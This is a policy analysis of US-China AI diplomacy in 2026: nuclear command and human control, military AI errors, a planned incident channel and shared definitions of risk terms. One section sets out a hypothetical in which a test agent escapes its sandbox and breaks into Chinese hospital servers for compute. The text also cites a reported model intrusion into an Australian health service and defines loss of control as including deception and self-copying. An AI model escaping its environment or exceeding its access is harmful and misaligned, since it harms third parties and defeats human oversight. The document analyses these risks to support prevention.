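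The experts could keep meeting for years and achieve nothing, so the more important evidence is whether anyone acts differently afterwards. American sceptics should take notice if Beijing reports an incident that embarrasses a Chinese company, or if a Chinese laboratory adopts a test that its experts first heard about in the talks. Chinese sceptics should take notice if Washington warns Beijing about a dangerous flaw in software that Chinese hospitals use, since such help would be hard to explain as containment. If American officials instead used what they learned in the talks to justify new sanctions, or Chinese officials demanded chips before discussing an accident, even narrow talks would have become part of the trade dispute.

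## Human control over nuclear weapons and other military AI

The clearest agreement between China and the United States on AI is that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed this in Lima in November 2024. Two years later, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on a similar rule for other military action, but there is much less evidence of this second agreement.

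### The 2024 statement

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the point. The nuclear statement is therefore firmer than the leaders' 2023 understanding on AI talks, which each government described differently.

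In unofficial talks, experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had already agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the Geneva talks of May 2024. Biden and Xi later adopted that point, but not the experts' agreement that AI-enabled weapons need appropriate human oversight and must follow the laws of war. Those laws require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and avoid civilian harm that is out of proportion to the military gain.

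The promise required little of either government, since neither had announced any plan to let a computer launch nuclear weapons. But it sets a public standard. Any official in either country who later proposed automating a launch would have to explain why their leader's promise no longer applied.

### What the 2024 statement leaves out

The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the information behind it. An AI system could interpret satellite and radar signals, report incoming missiles, estimate their targets and recommend a response. A president with only minutes to act would still formally decide, but might have no information except what the AI system provided.

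In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. If software had merged all the data into a single high-confidence warning, Petrov would have had less reason to doubt it.

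The 2024 Lima statement is narrower than the promise the United States, Britain and France made in 2022 to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Lima statement has no equivalent to "informing", which would cover early warning and advice on targets.

The omission matters because AI may already be in use in work connected to nuclear forces. In early 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon told its forces to stop using the company's AI within six months. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that an internal Pentagon memo hinted at the technology's use in areas including nuclear weapons and missile defence. Such use could range from scheduling maintenance to advising commanders, and nearly all of it would be compatible with the Lima statement.

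Biden and Xi did not define "human control" or say how to verify it. Verification would be very hard because an inspector watching an officer at a console could not tell how much the officer relied on the software, and neither government is likely to show the other the code in its most secret systems.

### The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026

Bessent described the new understanding on the television channel CNBC the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. AsiaOne quotes three versions of it from the same interview, using the administration's term "SI", for "super intelligence":

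- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without "a human being involved".

The three versions would lead to different rules. Suppose a commander approves an attack and sends out a hundred drones that each choose their own targets. The first version seems to forbid this, because the drones make military decisions without a person. The third allows it, because a human launched the operation. Under the second, the answer depends on whether each drone strike counts as "major", a term Bessent did not define.

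"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi used in their 2024 statement. The Shenzhen understanding would still cover a nuclear strike, since that is plainly a major military operation.

There appears to be no published text of the understanding and no Chinese confirmation of it. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention an agreement on military decisions. The technology site TechRadar noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

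Xi may well have agreed, since he had publicly called for AI to remain under human control. But the only known account comes from Treasury Secretary Bessent, who does not oversee the armed forces and was presenting the understanding as a major achievement of Trump's trip. The 2024 statement remains a firmer commitment than this understanding, which is best treated as Bessent's description of a conversation until Beijing confirms it or the two governments publish a text.

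### What "a human is involved" can mean

A near miss in the spring of 2026 shows that human involvement guarantees little. CNN revealed in September that, during the US war with Iran, an analyst had used AI to produce a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

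Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes CNN's findings in more detail. The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary analysis.

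Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the evidence and called off the operation. According to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which reproduces part of CNN's text, this check came "just before the planned operation".

Two officers could receive the same report and make different decisions about sending the boarding party. One, with other decisions waiting, might see an alarming conclusion in the usual format from the usual command and approve the boarding in twenty seconds. The other might ask which line of the manifest names the components and whether anyone has read the intercepts in full. If he learned that a chatbot drew the conclusion and that nobody had checked it, he would hold back the operation.

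Both officers were "involved", and either could truthfully say that a human made the decision, but only the second exercised much control. In the real case, people took part throughout. An analyst wrote the question, and others prepared the boarding. The Shenzhen understanding would not have prevented any of it, since the AI did not act autonomously. The 2024 statement would not have applied either, because nobody was deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon.

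CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions. According to the Huxiu commentary, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson was not aware of the incident when reporters asked about it. One of CNN's sources claimed that the report "almost started a war", which may be too strong. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. An inspection in a Saudi port found none, and the accusation caused lasting resentment in China but no fighting. The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI. However, an armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, because the crew might have resisted.

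Huxiu's commentator believes the near miss led the two governments to agree in September on a channel for AI incidents. The main evidence is that CNN published its story two days before the negotiators met. Neither government has publicly linked the near miss to the agreement.

### Why careful checking is difficult

Armed forces adopt AI largely to save time, but people need time to check its output. In January 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy for an "AI-first" military, with AI supporting decisions from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The Pentagon's principles require staff to exercise appropriate judgment when they use AI. But CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

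A large number of targets can make careful checking almost impossible. Military Times reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, with software generating hundreds of the coordinates. One officer reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would have less than 90 seconds for each. Spending an hour on each would take about 42 officers working around the clock. Armed forces can divide this work among many people and prepare some targets in advance, but any promise of human control depends on how many people they assign to check targets.

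One of the American strikes on Iran hit an elementary school and killed more than 150 people. According to Military Times, preliminary findings suggested that US Central Command had used outdated intelligence that did not show the school, and a central question for the inquiries was whether a human had verified the target. Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans, not AI. If they are right, the strike shows that a human decision is not necessarily safe, because an officer who approves a target from an old database can make the same mistake as a program that reads it.

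People may also check AI output less as they get used to it. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school which found that users of language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results and rely on the AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Properly trained officers might do better than ordinary users, but they would often have to decide under far more pressure.

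### Declarations and votes on military AI

The US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023, already addresses this kind of overreliance. More than 50 states have endorsed the non-binding text, but China did not. Endorsing states agree to train the people who use military AI to understand its limits and to guard against "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine too readily. The cargo ship incident suggests that the Pentagon had not fully followed the declaration's advice.

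China has been more willing to endorse texts that others wrote, though not all of them. The Netherlands held the first meeting on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, and both China and the United States endorsed its general call to action. At the next meeting, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" and China did not. The blueprint included the wider nuclear wording, which covers human control over actions that inform a decision as well as the decision itself. China accepted the narrower statement in Lima two months later. It may have objected to other parts of the blueprint, but its acceptance of only the narrower wording suggests that early warning and targeting advice will be harder to agree on.

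By the third meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the United States had also pulled back. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither China nor the United States did.

The United States has changed how it votes at the United Nations on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on these weapons by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted for it and China abstained. In 2025 the United States, Russia and a few other countries voted against another resolution on the subject, but China did not.

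In a 2022 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, China defined unacceptable ones very narrowly. A weapon would have to be lethal, work without any human intervention, be impossible to stop once started, strike indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that hunts for targets by itself but can be switched off would not fit that definition. China can therefore support a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons without giving up much military capability.

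### Widening and deepening the nuclear commitment

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to bring other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, into the 2024 statement, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He also wants to take the statement to the UN and other multilateral bodies, and to turn its principle into detailed rules for assessing and controlling risks.

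Extending the Lima statement to other nuclear-armed states is easier in principle. Britain and France have already promised more than it requires, so their signatures would add little protection. Russia's would matter more because it inherited a Soviet system designed to help launch a retaliatory strike if an attack killed the country's leaders, but its votes against UN resolutions on autonomous weapons suggest that it would be hard to persuade. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons, and a commitment without them would not cover some dangerous rivalries.

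Deepening would do more to address the gaps in the statement. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic, and wants the two countries to agree on "red lines" instead. A useful one might be that no government raises the alert level of its nuclear forces on an AI warning unless a separate sensor, checked by a person, confirms it. Another might require every AI-written warning to carry a label identifying it as AI-written and listing the evidence used. The analyst's report on the Chinese ship would have looked much less authoritative with such a label.

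Governments could not easily verify compliance with either rule, but each government would have its own reasons to follow both. No country wants to start a nuclear war because of a software error. Sun's colleague Xiao Qian warns that one side could also mistake a malfunction in the other's AI for a deliberate attack, so each benefits from the other's caution. Fear of being too slow is what would tempt governments to break such rules. A government that expected an enemy to destroy its missiles within minutes might decide it could not wait for a second sensor.

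## The government dialogue and the channel for AI incidents

The Chinese and US governments held talks on AI under Biden in 2024 and have done so again since Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The recent talks have produced a standing dialogue and an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents. But neither government has published rules for the channel, so it is hard to say how the channel would work in an emergency.

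### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments staffed their delegations to Geneva differently. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included Seth Center, the acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Chinese Foreign Ministry put its department for North America and Oceania in charge, although its arms control department handles global negotiations on AI. The Chinese delegation also included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

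Geopolitechs inferred from this that Washington wanted a specialist exchange about safety, while Beijing treated AI as one more subject in the overall relationship, like climate change. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, particularly by China, which probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. Outside government, American experts mostly asked whether China took seriously the risk that advanced models would help someone make weapons of mass destruction, while Chinese experts asked how far export controls would go.

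Both governments called the meeting constructive, but Geopolitechs described it as "dialogue for the sake of dialogue". The two governments agreed only that AI brings opportunities and risks and needs global governance.

The newsletter still predicted a second round, and both governments expected one too. When Jake Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, the two sides discussed holding it at an appropriate time. It never took place, and neither government seems to have explained why. The most likely reason is the change of president. Trump won the election that November, revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 and then fought a trade war with China for much of the year. The first round achieved little, which may have made it easier to let the talks lapse, but that can't be the whole explanation, because both governments were still planning another round three months later.

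### From Beijing to New York, May to September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart government talks on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's first readout of the visit explicitly mentioned technology. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed the agreement in answer to a question on 19 May, four days after the visit ended, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump spoke of "standard guardrails", but The Next Web pointed out that neither government had said on the record what these would cover.

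Arranging the first exchange took four months. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials hoped to meet before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent would lead the American side, but the governments had not yet settled the agenda or the other participants, according to Quartz (2026).

The two sides met in New York on Sunday 20 September. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent came with Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative. Despite its headline, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI one sentence, after several on trade.

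These officials were much more senior than those in Geneva. A vice premier and a Treasury secretary can make promises that a department of the Foreign Ministry cannot. But public accounts name only economic and trade officials, who would need specialists to tell them whether an intrusion came from a runaway AI agent or an ordinary hacker. Time was also short, and Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will China and the US Discuss at November's AI Dialogue?") cites someone involved on the Chinese side as saying that negotiators therefore left specific problems for November. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, often floats official thinking before ministries do.

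### The American and Chinese texts compared

Each government published a list of results after Xi's visit. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and its passage on AI appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), where AI is seventh of the eight items.

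| Clause | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
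| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

Apart from the dispute over the name, the two texts match so closely that officials almost certainly negotiated them together. This agreement is an improvement on 2023, when only the American readout gave reducing risk as the purpose of talks. Both governments have now put risks in writing, although neither text mentions misuse or loss of control, both of which Xi had raised with Trump at the White House.

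The Chinese and American wordings differ slightly over November, and the difference could matter. In the Chinese original, the next *duihua* (对话), or dialogue, will be held in November, which seems to mean a meeting of the new body. The American wording, an "exchange" by November, is looser, and The Korea Times took it to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen.

The clause on incidents commits the two governments to set up a channel, but not to use it. The 1971 American–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, by contrast, obliged each government to notify the other. The clause also sets no threshold for which incidents qualify. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed, before the summit, alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. The published texts refer only to "incidents", so the negotiators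 either dropped the American limit or left the question for later.

People close to the two governments also have different hopes for the dialogue. Diao Daming of Renmin University told China's state radio that the two countries would act as a "dual engine" for global AI governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A working arrangement for warnings would fit both views, but expanding it into common rules for developers would conflict with Kratsios's.

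### Shenzhen and the exchange due in November

On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, whose aims included preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. A week later the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

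Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" but does not say what these are. It also reports Trump's remark that both men were very interested in superintelligence. The evidence for the agreement is thin, since BigGo Finance is a small financial news site and no official text seems to support the phrase. In an interview the next day, Bessent described an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which Beijing has not confirmed. AsiaOne's account of the interview mentions no working session on AI and no progress on the incident channel.

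It is therefore unclear whether the November exchange took place. It did if a conversation between the leaders counts, but if the Chinese text meant a session of officials, there was no public sign of one by early December. Officials may have met without announcing it, perhaps in Shenzhen, or the session may have been delayed.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be Trump and Xi's fourth meeting of 2026. Trade is likely to take up most of their time. They have yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to AsiaOne, and their tariff truce may still be unsettled, although BigGo Finance reports that they agreed in Shenzhen to keep it. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new American chip curbs and changing politics in Washington would also test the relationship. Stan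 reports that the United States, as host, has asked the G20 to leave AI governance alone, so a joint statement on it is unlikely. Trump and Xi could still name the offices that will run the incident channel, which would take them a few minutes and be more useful than another general statement.

### What the channel's rules must settle

An incident channel sets out in advance who warns whom, and about what. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people have compared the new U.S.-China channel to the Cold War "red telephone". But if an AI agent breaks into a server, a president can learn about it without a special phone, and the engineers trying to stop the agent need the information most.

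In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed the literature and nine existing reporting systems. They identified seven decisions that designers must make: what the goal is, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, whether harm must already have happened, how to enforce reporting, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. Their definition of an incident includes events that could have caused harm but did not.

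That definition suits a system for learning from mistakes, but it would send too many reports to an emergency line. Laboratories test agents constantly, and many tests end with the agent doing something it shouldn't. Two governments could sensibly use a low threshold for routine reports, perhaps sent every few months, and a high one for urgent warnings.

A proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank in Washington, makes a similar separation. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body with four jobs:

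1. agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
2. share information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own rules
3. set procedures for notifying each other of incidents
4. consult after an incident and review what happened.

Representatives appointed by each government would run a coordinating group. Its subgroups would bring in technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists on both the military and civilian sides, and each side would have a lead agency. The governments would set up this structure in phases. Existing defence channels would handle incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as a drone straying too close to a ship.

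Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two defence ministries signed in January 1998. It provides for regular meetings and working groups where officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. The two militaries did not agree on rules for how their ships and aircraft should behave when they met until 2014, and those rules were voluntary.

Godek and Elmgren argue that such US–China talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The 2026 dialogue does not yet do well on the first two conditions, because its second session is unaccounted for and its scope, "risks and benefits related to AI", is very broad. Both governments do seem to want the dialogue. Under the maritime agreement, the first rules came 16 years after the first meetings, and AI is changing far too quickly for a wait that long.

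Yuyuan Tantian proposes a more demanding agenda for November. It wants the two governments to grade AI risks and decide which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then agree which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. Yuyuan Tantian argues that without notification there will be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. It also wants a broader framework for AI in which more countries have a say.

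| Question | Governments so far | Godek and Elmgren | Yuyuan Tantian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which incidents? | "Serious" ones, according to Bessent | Those in a shared set of definitions | Those in an agreed list, including escapes |
| Who warns? | The government whose models are involved, according to Bessent | Lead agencies, under agreed procedures | The two governments |
| How fast? | Swiftly, according to Bessent | A matter for the procedures | Within a fixed time, not yet chosen |
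| What follows? | No public rule | Consultation and joint review | Some sanction for failing to report |

The last row contains a conflict, because a government that expects punishment for reporting late may decide not to report at all. Aviation authorities have long dealt with a similar problem by protecting pilots who report their own errors. Beijing and Washington cannot fine each other, so the sanction would probably be public blame or a suspension of talks. Suspending talks would remove the channel just when it had failed. It would be better to require a late reporter to explain the delay at the next review.

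### A hypothetical escape

Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking skills on a Friday night. The agent finds a gap in its test environment and reaches the internet. To get the computing power it needs to finish its task, it breaks into a hosting company in Guizhou, whose servers run the appointment systems of several Chinese hospitals.

Milder versions of this have already happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records. Australia is an American ally and was unlikely to mistake the intrusion for an act of war.

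In the Guizhou case, the Chinese government would probably find out first. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require companies to report significant cybersecurity incidents on their networks within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one hour. By early Saturday morning, officials in Beijing could know that a skilled intruder using American IP addresses was inside a system that hospitals depend on. They would have no particular reason to suspect a laboratory accident. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one government could misread such an event as an attack.

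Even if the company noticed the escape on Saturday afternoon, the US government might not know about it, because Trump's June order does not require the company to tell anyone. California's law on frontier models gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's clause on loss of control applies only if someone has been killed or hurt. The company's lawyers could plausibly advise it to investigate before reporting, while Chinese officials were deciding how to respond to what they believed was an American operation.

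If the company does call Washington, it is unclear which agency it should contact. The Treasury leads the dialogue, but CAISI knows the models, the FBI investigates intrusions and the National Security Agency understands the hacking. Somebody would then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to justify a warning. Nobody has died, but some patients have missed appointments. Under the original American proposal, which covered threats to national security, officials might disagree about whether to send the warning.

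The same uncertainty exists in Beijing. He Lifeng's staff handle the trade talks, the internet regulator handles cybersecurity incidents, and the Ministry of State Security hunts for foreign spies. If the warning arrives at an economic office on a Saturday night, it could take hours to reach the people treating the intrusion as espionage.

Deciding what to include in the warning would also be difficult. The American side could safely share the time of the escape and the addresses the agent used. But if the agent got in through a previously unknown software flaw, Chinese defenders would need the details to fix it, and Chinese hackers could use those details to attack American systems that still had the flaw. The governments could agree in advance to send the addresses immediately and the details of the flaw as soon as a fix exists. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also cited by EconoTimes, similarly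 suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government caught hacking could falsely blame an escaped AI agent. Chinese officials would want logs from the company, which would be reluctant to hand over records that show how its model works. These problems are a good reason to begin with routine reports, as Godek and Elmgren propose, because a government that has honestly reported several embarrassing accidents is easier to believe when it reports a dangerous one.

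The agent must then be shut down. The American company may be the only party that knows how to do this quickly, but the agent is now running on a Chinese server. If the company's engineers log in without permission to remove it, they commit a second intrusion. No published rule covers a request for access or specifies who in China could grant it within an hour.

Bessent described each government as warning the other about incidents involving its own models. But if a criminal in a third country downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and used it to attack a hospital network in Ohio, the Chinese developer would not know about the attack, so Beijing would have nothing to report. For open models, the channel would also need to let the victim's government ask the developer's government for help.

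### Unanswered calls

The most common objection to any US–China emergency line is that Beijing has repeatedly declined to answer calls. The two governments set up a direct line between their leaders in 1998, and it has a poor record.

- **May 1999:** American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. President Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin to apologise. Jiang did not speak to him for about a week.
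- **April 2001:** A US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. Chinese officials did not return the US ambassador's calls for hours and held the crew for 11 days.
- **August 2022:** The military talks that Beijing cancelled over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan included meetings under the maritime agreement, which resumed only in April 2024.
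- **February 2023:** After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. The Chinese ministry said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for one.

If an American agent shut down Chinese hospitals, China could easily refuse a call out of anger again. People often reply that the earlier refusals were a way to show anger in political disputes, whereas an AI accident would be a technical problem and the caller would be offering help. This is only half convincing, because in 1999 the caller was the side at fault and wanted to apologise, and Jiang still refused the call.

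A channel that doesn't depend on a conversation would work better. Chinese officials often cannot speak to foreigners in a crisis until the leadership has decided on a position, which may explain some of their silence. A written alert with addresses and times would be useful even without a reply, because an engineer in Guizhou could use it while Beijing was still considering its answer. Washington and Moscow opened centres of this kind in 1988, where duty officers exchange notifications day and night. However, Washington would not know whether anyone had read the alert, or what China was about to do.

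Contact has also worked at times. In October 2020, when American officials believed that China feared an attack, General Mark Milley called his Chinese counterpart, who took the call, to reassure him. In September 2024, Beijing gave Washington some advance notice before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific. That notice was easy to prepare because China had planned the launch, but it is still evidence that Beijing will send a warning when it sees a benefit in avoiding a misunderstanding.

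The two militaries seem to accept that their existing arrangements are not good enough. Alongside the AI agreement, they promised in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to Xinhua. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability more durable than the two leaders' personal relationship.

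When hotlines have failed, it has mostly been because a government did not answer, but an AI channel is at least as likely to fail because a company has not told its own government that an AI system has escaped. Regular test messages would show whether the other government answers. Only compulsory domestic reporting would address companies' failure to report, and each government can require it without the other's consent.

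## Shared definitions and exchange between experts

A US warning to China that an AI agent is "out of control" will help only if officials in both countries use the phrase for the same kind of event. Scholars from the two countries began comparing their terms years before the governments agreed on an incident channel. Scientists have also drawn up lists of things that no AI system should do. Bessent wants the two governments to exchange methods for testing new models.

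### Whether common terms reduce risk

The history of arms control offers evidence on both sides. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but they never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The Soviet Union then replaced many of its light missiles with much larger ones, and many Americans concluded that it had cheated. An agreed definition might have prevented the quarrel, or at least trying to write one might have exposed the disagreement before anyone signed.

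In 2015 the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty published a joint glossary of nuclear terms, with China leading the working group. China's arsenal has more than doubled since then. Nobody expected the glossary to limit arsenals, but China's example shows that a government can understand its rivals' terms and still build more weapons.

Shared definitions of AI terms would therefore help most when neither country wants a conflict, for instance if an AI agent escapes from a laboratory in one country and the other has to decide whether it is under attack.

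Definitions can also favour one side. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence's Greatest Risk?*, Dong Ting (2025), a fellow at Tsinghua University, argues that American talk of "existential risks" from frontier models presents Silicon Valley companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" supports its claim that a few nations should not monopolise the subject. Dong regards this competition over definitions as a necessary way of learning about an uncertain technology. That may be optimistic, but it is a good reason to ask each side to explain its terms before asking both to sign a single list.

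Researchers who write in English have not agreed on what the main terms mean either, so translation is only part of the problem. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no definition of loss of control that policymakers could act on. Müller and Snell (2026) complain that even people who write about the subject at length rarely establish what control is. Their own definition is based on setting and achieving goals.

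### The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary

The best-known attempt to compare terms came out of unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Each team wrote its own glossary so that the other could see exactly what it meant, although China Daily called the result a "shared glossary".

The American half, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), takes many of its definitions from Pentagon documents but states that none of the definitions is official. The working group behind the Chinese half, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), has fourteen named members. Two teach at the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology, and two more are retired senior colonels. The group relied partly on the People's Liberation Army's dictionary.

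The teams chose terms that matter for the military use of AI. Both halves follow the same order, from weapons to the relationship between people and machines. Each team had to define some terms that were foreign to it. The Chinese team wrote that "chain of command" and "decision point" have only approximate equivalents in Chinese. The American team had no ready definition of "intelligent weapons", so it borrowed a definition of intelligence in unmanned vehicles.

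The American and Chinese definitions of "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners and diplomats often use about autonomous weapons, differ. The American definition requires operators to make informed and conscious decisions, know enough about the target and the situation to judge whether an attack is lawful, and be properly trained on a well-tested weapon. The Chinese group noted that the phrase is not an official military term and defined it as people confirming the weapon's work at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and just before it strikes.

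If an officer approved a target in twenty seconds because of an AI report that nobody had checked, that would satisfy the Chinese wording but not the American one. If a well-trained crew sent a drone into an area they knew contained only enemy radars and let it choose which one to hit, that could count as meaningful control under the American definition but not under the Chinese one, because nobody confirms the target before the strike.

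The entries on transparency matter more for civilian AI. The American glossary defines transparency as the extent to which people can get information about an AI system. The Chinese entry is similar but adds that transparency must not harm national interests or those of "all stakeholders". A Chinese laboratory could therefore withhold accident records and still be transparent under this definition. American companies also keep such records secret, but they cannot cite the American definition as their reason.

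### Additions on catastrophe and loss of control

The two teams met in Munich in February 2025 for the twelfth round of their talks. They proposed 20 more terms, all related to risk, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

Some of the new American definitions set exact thresholds. They define a "catastrophic" risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of a nation's population or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. For the United States, 20 percent is nearly 70 million people, so an engineered disease that killed ten million Americans would not count as catastrophic unless it also met the infrastructure or environment threshold. The American glossary defines "existential" risk with the same percentages for the whole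 world, whereas most researchers reserve that word for human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Negotiators would still need to check that these are the thresholds they want.

In January 2026 Brookings added one more term, evidently "loss of control", since Tsinghua CISS published its own entry on it the same day. The American definition is a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself. In the Chinese entry, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Li Qiang, a professor of military law, found no established Chinese definition. He proposed that loss of control means either that people cannot effectively supervise the system and intervene, or that it fails to operate according to the objectives they intended.

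The second alternative makes the Chinese definition much broader. If a shop's AI agent wrongly refunds a thousand customers before the owner switches it off, it has failed to do what the owner intended, but nobody has lost the ability to direct it. Li's entry also follows TC260 in including the spread of weapons knowledge to terrorists, which Americans would call misuse. Officials setting the threshold for the incident channel would therefore need to agree on what "loss of control" covers.

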